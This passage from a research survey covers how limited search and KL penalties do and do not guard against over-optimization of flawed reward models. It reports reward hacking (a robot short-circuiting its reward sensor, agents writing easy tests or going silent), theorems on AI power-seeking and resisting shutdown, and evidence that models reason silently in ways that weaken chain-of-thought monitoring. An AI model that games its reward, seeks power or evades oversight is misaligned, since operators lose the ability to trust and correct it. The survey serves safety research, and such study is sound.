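When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score a great deal while its KL divergence from the base policy stays small. The whole gain can be error, leaving the outputs no better than before. In such cases, the density ratio between the two policies can grow without limit even as the KL divergence falls toward zero. Light-tailed scores don't allow a large gain at a small divergence. If scores are normally distributed under the base policy, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average by only about half a standard deviation.

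A cap on samples blocks the policies in this table. To return the one-in-a-billion error in 1 percent of uses, best-of-n sampling would need about ten million samples. A low KL divergence does not give operators this protection, however low it is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* does not claim that training would usually find these policies, and considers other outcomes more likely under a simple penalty.

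Another of its theorems applies to quantilizers that pick at random among outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If the scorer's errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, the average true quality of the chosen outputs falls back to that of the base policy as the threshold rises. This loss of benefit at extreme budgets does not weaken the limit on harm.

It is not clear whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors. One study tested two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. It scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. Two of the three sets of scores looked light-tailed and the third was ambiguous. The study also searched directly for sequences with very high scores, but a policy that produced the best one 1 percent of the time would have required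 about 13 nats of divergence from the base policy to gain a few hundredths of a point.

Tests for heavy-tailed errors could not cover all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and light tails do not guarantee good outputs if the errors depend on quality. In one counterexample, the scorer makes errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. Strong selection then returns only outputs in that range, even though the errors are normally distributed. Developers can remove a heavy tail by capping the score, but a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

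### Small KL divergence can hide a large change

The base policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, so a policy can stay close to the model and still act unlike the people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem undermines the standard method of fine-tuning language models, in which reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring outputs while a KL penalty keeps the model close to its imitative base.

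Suppose an engineer never deletes a backup without checking it. A model trained on the engineer's work might give that action a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it has not seen enough to rule it out. The model is still an excellent imitation, with a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats measured from the engineer to the model. A new policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the engineer, because it sometimes does something the engineer never does. The n-fold limit has the same problem. Best-of-10 sampling is at most ten times as likely as the model to delete an unchecked backup, but its rate can still exceed any multiple of the engineer's, which is zero.

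Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an ideal imitator, which gives weight to every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen, and more weight to those with shorter programs. One possible explanation is that the trusted person behaves normally until some event that has never happened, and from then on pursues the highest possible reward by any means. This fits the past data as well as the ordinary explanation does, however much data there is. It gets less weight only because its program must also describe the event, the reward and the search for a plan. If that takes k extra bits, the imitator must give this explanation at least $2^{-k}$ as much weight as the ordinary one. A policy can therefore switch to near-maximal reward once the event happens, and its total KL divergence from the imitator rises by only about 0.69k nats, however long it continues.

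More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

The theorem is a serious problem for a KL penalty but much less so for a cap on samples. If the switch takes 300 bits, it adds at most about 208 nats of KL divergence. Over a million tokens, that averages about 0.0002 nats per token, too little for a per-token penalty to deter. Best-of-n sampling over whole outputs might need as many as $2^{300}$ draws to find the same behavior, which is infeasible. But stepwise search could find it with far fewer samples, because best-of-2 selection at each of 300 steps can raise the behavior's probability by a factor of up to $2^{300}$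 if the scorer favors the right choice at every step.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a real model by training an agent to play a teacher in a chat, with Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base policy and the student. The agent received more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. It had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

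GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and picked the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silent turns were about as frequent as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor total KL divergence instead of KL divergence per token.

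A budget of 10 nats is large for best-of-n sampling over whole conversations, which needs about 60,000 samples to reach it and about 1.3 billion to reach 20 nats. Best-of-16 uses at most 1.8 nats. Stepwise search can reach 10 nats quickly, because best-of-4 selection can add 0.64 nats per step and so pass 10 nats after 16 steps.

The experiment confirms that an agent can push a model into simple behavior that people rarely show while staying close to the base policy. It does not confirm the part of the theorem about near-maximal reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model and training were too weak to show the full failure. They also considered other measures of distance, including total variation, which adds up the changes in probability. Total variation is worse because the only actions it allows to become more likely are ones that maximize the flawed reward, even when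 the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

One proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the trusted person's behavior assigns to it, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, its estimate for every action is at most the trusted person's true rate. An output that is at most n times as likely as under the cautious imitator is then also at most n times as likely as under the trusted person. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and it will sometimes ask for help instead of acting.

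The objection therefore matters only at large budgets for systems that choose among a few complete outputs, provided that operators measure how often the model itself causes harm, not how often the people it imitates do. For systems that rely on a KL penalty during training, the objection can matter even when the penalty looks strict.

### Optimization inside the base policy

A small search budget limits the search around a model but not the optimization inside it. Some of that optimization comes from distillation, as in AlphaZero's training, and from reinforcement learning.

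Models can also do more reasoning within a single draw than operators can see. A token cap limits the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model often writes out before it answers, but models can increasingly solve hard problems without one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take the same students about 6 minutes.

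AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

This trend seems to come from ordinary progress in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower *perplexity*, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence for the perplexity link and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs some of its layers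 repeatedly. Extra loops add computation but no tokens, so a cap on tokens would not limit them.

When a model reasons silently, it may solve a problem mostly by recognizing its type rather than by searching for high-scoring actions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, suggest that a highly capable agent trained by reinforcement learning may come to optimize goals of its own, but they label this as speculation.

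The n-fold limit holds whatever happens inside the base policy. But the base policy's rate of harm can change with every new model, so a rate measured on the old model is not a reliable estimate for the new one, and the number of samples doesn't reflect the change. If a stronger model has also learned to exploit the scorer, its rate of harm may have risen as much as its success rate. AISI notes that agents have already misbehaved in its own tests.

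This refutes, at every budget, the argument that a system is safe because it can barely search. It doesn't refute the argument from closeness to the base policy, but it does require operators to remeasure the rate of harm whenever the model changes.

### The cost in capability

Some critics accept that limited search is safer but doubt that anyone will want it. Jermyn thought that a bigger model was a better use of compute than more samples. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats satisficers and quantilizers as ways to avoid exploiting flaws in the reward, since finding those flaws should take more optimization than finding the intended behavior. It describes them as unlikely to be cost-effective because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, including the harmless parts.

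The size of this drawback depends heavily on the task. For a perfectly accurate scorer, the table compares a task where quality varies smoothly, such as writing a summary, with a hard problem that the base policy solves once in 10,000 tries.

| Samples (n) | Gain in average quality, in standard deviations | Chance of solving the hard problem | Ceiling on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 10 |
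| 100 | 2.5 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | nearly 100% | 1,000,000 |

For the summary, going from ten samples to a million takes 100,000 times the compute and only about triples the gain, so a company would probably keep the budget small for commercial reasons. For the hard problem, the chance of success rises almost in proportion to the budget until success is close to certain. Operators will want large budgets where success is rare and easy to recognize, because a small budget would give up most of the value.

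Google DeepMind puts more hope in limiting how far ahead an agent plans. A coding agent that writes tests and then writes code to pass them can learn to write easy tests if its reward depends on the final result. *MONA* (2025) describes an alternative in which training rewards each step separately, and an overseer's approval of the step replaces any reward for its later consequences. The agent then gains nothing from writing easy tests, even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick. This restricts what the agent optimizes for but leaves it free to search hard within each step.

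Because an agent trained with *MONA* learns only from immediate approval, it may plan badly over long periods unless the overseer can recognize good plans. *MONA* removes the incentive for multi-step exploits but doesn't make them impossible, and its designers found it hard to state precise theorems. For instance, an agent that optimizes over a longer horizon can sometimes earn less total reward than one with a shorter horizon. According to Google DeepMind, *MONA* was the only one of these methods that researchers had tested in frontier systems by 2025.

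Small search budgets limit capability, which is a reason to expect operators to increase them on tasks where more search improves results. The lost capability is not evidence that small budgets of any size are unsafe.

### Power-seeking and instability

A system can optimize mildly and still prefer options that give it more control. Turner and Tadepalli study this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. Going left leads to a ghost and immediate death, while going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, an agent that maximizes value stays alive in four of the six possible orders, because two of the three outcomes require it. In general, if one set of outcomes contains several copies of another, most goals favor the larger set. Staying alive, keeping options open and gaining resources usually lead to larger sets of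 outcomes, and this is what Turner and Tadepalli mean by seeking power.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for satisficers, for quantilizers and for agents that draw k outcomes and keep the best one, for every k of at least 1. With k = 2, the Pac-Man agent dies 56 percent of the time if the ghost has the highest value, 33 percent if it has the middle value and 11 percent if it has the lowest. So the agent is more likely to survive than die in four of the six possible orderings of the three outcomes.

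The tendency to survive depends little on optimization. When k = 1, the agent picks one outcome at random and survives two times in three, because two of the three outcomes are survival. Averaged over all six preference orders, an agent that keeps the best of k draws also survives exactly two times in three, for any k. The theorem assumes that the draws come from a uniform distribution over outcomes, so the tendency is already in the base policy.

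The power-seeking objection holds at every budget for a system that samples from a uniform distribution, but only at large budgets for one that samples from a policy that rarely seeks power. If a policy modeled on careful people resists being switched off in 1 of 1,000 samples, best-of-10 sampling resists at most 1 percent of the time, however many more outcomes resistance would open up. With 1,000 samples, that limit rises to 63 percent.

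Turner and Tadepalli also argued that agents were not dangerous at the time because they could not yet learn the complex action sequences that seeking power requires. In their example, an older learning algorithm playing the game Montezuma's Revenge never got out of the first room, so no choice of reward could make it seek anything outside. Better algorithms explore the whole level and can pursue many more goals, so this accidental safety shrinks as algorithms improve.

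*Embedded Agency* raises a different problem: a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own limits when it improves itself or builds another agent. If the human engineers it imitates normally build systems that use as much search as their compute allows, a quantilizer asked to write its successor's code will do the same. The n-fold limit still applies if operators count the successor's harm as part of the cost of the code, but then the base policy's average cost includes all the harm from the systems that human engineers build, and nobody knows how large that is.

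The same work describes a quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until a failure that may be sudden. People can turn this knob without the system's help. If the price of a sample halves every six months and a company keeps its spending constant, its budget doubles 16 times in eight years, from 16 samples to more than a million. Each doubling raises the ceiling on risk by at most a factor of two and will often improve test scores, so the company may never see a reason to stop.

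## Experiments that raise the number of samples

Researchers can test how long a small search budget keeps protecting against over-optimization by raising the number of samples, n, and measuring both the proxy score and the true quality of the output. True quality often improves over the first few samples and then declines while the proxy score keeps rising. The turning point depends heavily on the scorer, and with a good one, the output chosen from thousands of samples can still be much better than a single sample. Most of these experiments measure average quality on language tasks, but one from November 2026 counts safety violations by a simulated robot.

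### Early experiments

Paying people to grade thousands of answers to every question would be too expensive, so these experiments need a substitute for true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold" reward model as the substitute. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained other reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They then drew n answers to a question, picked the one a proxy scored highest and checked its gold score. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell.

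Research on deliberate mild optimization had started earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in a few situations. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. A robot that maximizes reward will stay in the shower. Their quantilizing agent instead visits every state, picks one at random from those whose reward passes a threshold, and stays there.

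Suppose at most 0.1 percent of states give a false reward and at least 3 percent pass a reward threshold of 0.97 out of 1. The agent then picks a false state at most about 3 percent of the time and loses at most about 6 percent of the maximum reward. Under similar conditions, an ordinary reward-maximizing agent can lose nearly all of it. This result is proved rather than measured, and it holds only because real rewards vastly outnumber false ones.

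Everitt and colleagues also show that some kinds of randomness don't help. Suppose 99 actions lead to the shower and one leads to a state that is almost as rewarding. An agent that picks actions at random, favoring higher-valued ones, still ends up in the shower nearly every time. A quantilizer that picks between the two states instead of among the actions ends up in the shower half the time.

Carey built his quantilizers by training them to imitate only the human attempts with the highest proxy scores. In one task, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line, and the proxy was how far right the car was. The agent trained to maximize this proxy parked on the right-hand hill. In the hopping task, where the proxy was forward lean, the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers had a theoretical guarantee only in video pinball, but they beat plain imitation only at hopping.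 The amount of data may explain this, since q = 0.01 leaves about 38 of the 3,835 hopping attempts to learn from but only about four of the 380 pinball games.

### The turning point

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyze when more samples start to do harm. Let r(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score percentile u. Since best-of-n sampling makes an output at that percentile $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely, the average true quality of its choice is

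$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

In their simplest example, r(u) is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled so that the best outputs have quality 1. True quality rises along the ranking up to the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. The formula gives the following results.

| Samples (n) | Mean score percentile | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
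| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Khalaf and colleagues call the peak, here at 12 or 13 samples, the *hacking threshold*. Beyond it, true quality falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence from the base policy continue to rise. They distinguish four cases, in which true quality improves with every increase in n, rises and then falls, falls and then rises ("reward grokking"), or falls from the start.

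They also state a theorem that the curve never turns more than once, whatever the true quality looks like, but this is too broad. Suppose that outputs between the 30th and 70th percentiles are good, as are those between the 98th and 99.5th, and that all others are worthless. Best-of-n then returns a good output 43 percent of the time with 2 samples, 16 percent with 10, 47 percent with 92 and less than 1 percent with 1,000, so the curve turns three times. The theorem does hold if r(u) changes direction at most once along the ranking, which is a reasonable guess for many scorers but not certain. A team that has found one peak therefore can't assume that quality will only fall from there, or that a second rise will last.

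Their procedure for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, looks for the n at which the slope of f is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor $1 + n\ln u$ is positive above percentile $e^{-1/n}$ (about 0.90 for n = 10) and negative below it, so a slightly larger budget makes outputs above that percentile more likely and outputs below it less likely. At the threshold budget, the quality gained from the outputs that become more likely exactly offsets the quality lost from those that become less likely.

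To use HedgeTune, a developer collects a set of outputs and scores each one with both the proxy and a trusted judge. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles, solves the equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. The judge can be slow and expensive because the developer needs it only for this calibration. If the curve turns more than once, the solution may be a minor peak or even a low point.

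HedgeTune can also tune two gentler methods. In soft best-of-n sampling, it adjusts how strongly the random choice favors high scores. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce *best-of-Poisson* sampling, which draws one output plus a random number of others, and HedgeTune sets the average number. Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for a given average score percentile. Its largest density ratio equals the average number of draws.

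They first tested these methods with a scorer they had broken on purpose. A small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the researchers reversed the scores at the top of the ranking so that better summaries there scored lower. Even when they reversed only the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n with a tuned setting got about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at roughly 50 samples and above. At 50 samples, ordinary best-of-n picks from the reversed region 92 percent of the time.

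In a second test, which used the gold-model design, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models as proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. They then used these proxies to choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. True quality fell more when the proxy had learned from less data or from corrupted labels. Some proxies made answers worse from the first extra sample, so the best budget was one sample. With others, true quality stayed flat or fell at small and medium budgets, then rose suddenly at large ones. Where true quality rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting reached the same peak and stayed close to it as n grew.

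### Math problems and better scorers

On math problems with known answers, researchers can measure true quality directly as the share of correct answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and used the open reward model OASST to pick one. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples. OASST ranked one long, methodical but wrong answer first of 1,000, and ranked a short correct answer to another question 976th.

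Their remedy is a *pessimistic* scorer, which penalizes unfamiliar answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the same language model. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so its error measures how unusual an answer is. The final score is the reward minus a multiple of that error. Under this scorer, the long wrong answer dropped from first place to 996th, and the short correct one rose to first.

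The table shows the best accuracy at any budget, then the accuracy at 512 samples. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard contains non-mathematical reasoning tasks.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

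The penalty greatly reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K. On the other two tests, combining the reward with the penalty gave worse results than the penalty alone, so the best policy was to ignore the reward and choose the most typical answer. This supports staying close to the base policy, at least when the scorer is unreliable.

A stronger scorer can prevent most of the decline. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) took the best of 8,192 answers from a different small model, Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models as scorers. They compared this with their own pessimistic method, which accepts each answer with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a cutoff. A setting caps the density ratio, and drawing more samples doesn't raise the cap. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy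 compared with a single sample, first for best-of-n and then for the pessimistic method. The MMLU results cover only its math and chemistry questions.

| Scorer (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
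| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

With OASST as the scorer, 8,192 samples gave worse answers than a single sample on two of the three tests, but with Llama-RM they gave much better answers on all three. A number of samples that suits one scorer can therefore be far too large for another on the same questions. The pessimistic method usually matched or beat best-of-n. However, many of the differences are within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues chose the method's best setting for each comparison.

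They also prove that best-of-n has a weaker guarantee than the best possible method. Let ε be the scorer's typical error on ordinary outputs (the square root of the average squared error). By the n-fold limit, the average squared error on the output that best-of-n chooses is at most nε², so the typical error is at most ε√n. If ε is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.2 at 100 samples and 1 at 2,500 samples, where it guarantees nothing. A small n limits this error but is more likely to miss good answers. With the best choice of n, best-of-n can guarantee a loss no greater than roughly ε to the power 2/3, or about 0.07 here, leaving constants aside. The pessimistic method guarantees a loss no greater than roughly ε, or 0.02.

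Sriraman and Block dispute what this means in practice, partly over how to measure error and performance. Multiplying every score by ten can greatly increase the scorer's squared error without changing which outputs best-of-n picks, so they instead count how often the scorer puts two outputs in the wrong order. They judge the results by win rate, and they proved that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal by that measure. They also point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the pessimistic method or needed fewer samples. Huang and colleagues accept that best-of-n is close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, as they are in all these tests.

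The two groups therefore disagree about whether best-of-n at its best n can match more complicated methods, but they agree that it gets worse when n is too large. Huang and colleagues add that in practice it may be impossible to know where the decline starts, especially for a single question. An operator who relies on a small n for protection has the same problem.

### A robot with a flawed simulator

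Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They tested it in simulation on 60 household-style cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark, where a robot has to move objects without grasping them wrongly, hitting obstacles or touching simulated human hands. They ran each case ten times at every budget, giving 600 episodes per setting. They counted an episode as a *safe completion* if the robot finished the task and broke no safety rule.

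The robot chose its movements in short chunks. At each decision, the model proposed N chunks, with N ranging from 1 to 75, and a second simulator predicted the effect of each over the next five control steps. The score weighted predicted safety and progress equally, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring chunk before choosing again. The researchers put errors only into the simulator used for scoring.

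The experiments tested three kinds of error. One added random noise of about 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects. The other two changed properties such as motor strength, friction and the weight of objects, so that the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The experiments compared these flawed scorers with a "perfect" one, which used the correct simulator but still looked only five steps ahead.

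| Scorer | Candidates per decision | Safe completions | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Across all 60 cases, more search with a flawed scorer slightly reduced the robot's violations compared with no search, from 10.3 to 9.1 percent on average over the three kinds of error. A perfect scorer would have cut them by 5.8 percentage points, so the flaws eliminated about four-fifths of the safety benefit.

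More search made results worse in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completions fell from 82 to 70 percent as N went from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. In a banana-placing task with an arm that responded too weakly, violations rose from 40 percent at N = 5 to 80 percent at N = 50, although the robot finished the task every time. When the robot had to hand over a soda can and the scorer worked from noisy positions, safe completions fell from 50 to 10 percent with no violations.

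This is weak evidence, because the groups are small and Khattar and colleagues picked them after seeing the results. The rise from 10 to 18 percent is a change from five to nine episodes out of 50, and the banana result rests on ten episodes per budget. When they repeated the tasks near human hands with 18 runs per case, violations still rose, from 13 to 20 percent. The pattern weakened on repetition in a group of obstacle tasks that had also shown a sharp decline.

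Their decision-by-decision analysis gives better evidence of how search finds the scorer's errors. A robot can choose an unsafe action because the scorer predicts the violation but gives more weight to progress, or because the scorer misses the violation. To isolate the second kind, they reused 40 of the cases with noisy positions and applied a strict rule that discards every candidate with a predicted violation. On the same recorded decisions, this rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. Some of the increase may come from the counting method, which leaves out decisions where the rule discarded every candidate. This happened at 268 decisions with 5 candidates and at none with 75.

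The same kind of mistake rose from 17 to 50 cases when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. Over the whole experiment, a larger budget helped the robot avoid the violations its simulator predicted but led it into more of those the simulator missed. No filter based on the simulator's predictions can remove the missed violations, and an operator who watched only those predictions would think the robot was safer than it was.

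The increase is much smaller than theory allows. An episode lasts up to 200 control steps, so the robot can choose up to 40 times. The limit of a 75-fold increase per choice compounds to about $10^{75}$ over the whole episode, which is too large to be useful. The sharpest rise that Khattar and colleagues highlight, in a group of obstacle tasks, was only fourfold, from 4 to 16 percent of episodes. The simulator's errors did not specifically favor dangerous actions, and most of the highest-scoring candidates were harmless.

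### Softer selection and recalibration

Khattar and colleagues then kept N at 75 and tried soft best-of-n, with four settings for how strongly a high score raised a sample's odds of being chosen. The table compares ordinary selection with the setting they highlighted for each kind of error.

| Error in the scorer | Safe completions, ordinary → soft | Violations, ordinary → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
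| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

The improvement is modest, and a different setting was best for each kind of error. Khattar and colleagues compared the settings on the same 60 cases, so the highlighted figures probably overstate what an operator would gain on new tasks. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of search. Soft selection also does not change the n-fold limit, which stays at 75 for each choice.

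Two of the soft results have a higher rate of safe completions than the perfect scorer with ordinary selection, which reached 49.8 percent. Part of this difference may be chance, but the scoring rule may also be flawed. A rule that looks five steps ahead can favor a movement that makes quick progress but leaves the robot badly placed for the rest of the task, even when the simulator is correct.

Recalibration gave mixed results. Khattar and colleagues adjusted the weights on safety and progress for each kind of error to get the best average result under the correct simulator. In the tasks near human hands with an arm that responded too strongly, soft selection at N = 75 led to violations in two of 50 episodes with the new weights, compared with six with the old ones. Across 57 held-out cases, the same weights reduced violations from 5.4 to 4.4 percent. With an arm that responded too weakly,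 the new weights increased violations from 3.2 to 5.1 percent and reduced safe completions.

With noisy positions, the procedure set the weight on safety to zero because the noise had made the predicted violations so unreliable that ignoring them improved the average score on the fitting data. Safe completions rose from 45.5 to 47.7 percent, but violations also rose, from 8.5 to 9.2 percent. A developer who tunes a system for its average result can set the safety weight to zero without intending to.

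### Rare failures and larger budgets

All of these experiments study failures that are common enough to measure. The robot broke a safety rule in about a tenth of its episodes even without search. If a base policy caused a much worse accident once in a million episodes, and search made it 75 times more likely, 600 episodes would have less than a 5 percent chance of including one. In the math tests, the worst outcome is a wrong answer, so no single output can outweigh the others as a real disaster would.

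The language experiments also draw from fixed pools of answers, 12,600 per prompt for Khalaf and colleagues and 20,000 for Huang and colleagues. If the base policy produces an exploit once in a million answers, about 98 percent of pools of 20,000 won't contain it, so no method of choosing from those pools can find it. A hacking threshold that a developer calculates from such a pool is the best budget only for the flaws in that pool, and a rarer flaw could make a much smaller budget the right choice.

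A scorer's behavior at these budgets is also weak evidence about its behavior at much larger ones. The robot chose among 75 candidates at a time, and the math experiments used at most 8,192 short answers. Large agents can do far more search than this on a single task, and they often use the result of one attempt to plan the next. The n-fold limit doesn't cover that kind of planning, and none of these experiments tested it.

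## What frontier agents do with larger budgets

The most capable AI agents run a command, read the result and decide what to try next, sometimes for hours and over tens of millions of tokens. Extra inference compute might make these agents more capable, and it might also make them behave worse. These effects are easy to confuse because a more capable agent can do more damage when it misbehaves. Evaluators have measured the effect on capability in detail but have only scattered results on behavior.

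### Capability as a curve

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, tested six models on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were three successive releases each from OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. The researchers added AISI's existing data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each run had a cap of between 5 million and 100 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote.

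Two simple aids helped the agents use such large budgets. When a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary the model wrote. The model could also submit up to 999 answers to the same task. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the software reported whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A run ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

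McFadyen and colleagues plot measured success against inference compute, as a *capability curve*, instead of reporting a single score. They count a run as a failure until its first correct answer and as a success from then on. If the curve is still rising when the tokens run out, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The table shows how much average scores rose from the budget that published tests usually allow (or the top of the range, where that budget varies) to the largest budget in the study.

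| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
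| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks look flat because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from 1 million tokens instead. Raising the budget from there to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. On academic questions, where the budget stopped at 5 million, the gain was about 22 percent. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

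HealthBench is an exception. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

In hacking, where an agent gets plenty of feedback, success rates kept rising with budget. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. A 50-million-token run cost about $10 on average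 and always less than $60, so a test that stops at 10 million misses attacks that almost anyone could afford.

A token cap mostly limits the length of the tasks an agent can finish, so it protects by making the agent less capable. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long task needs billions. The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

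These curves can't show over-optimization, because they can never fall. Once a run has produced a correct answer, it counts as a success even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. An operator who takes the agent's final answer could get worse results from a larger budget while the published curve stays flat.

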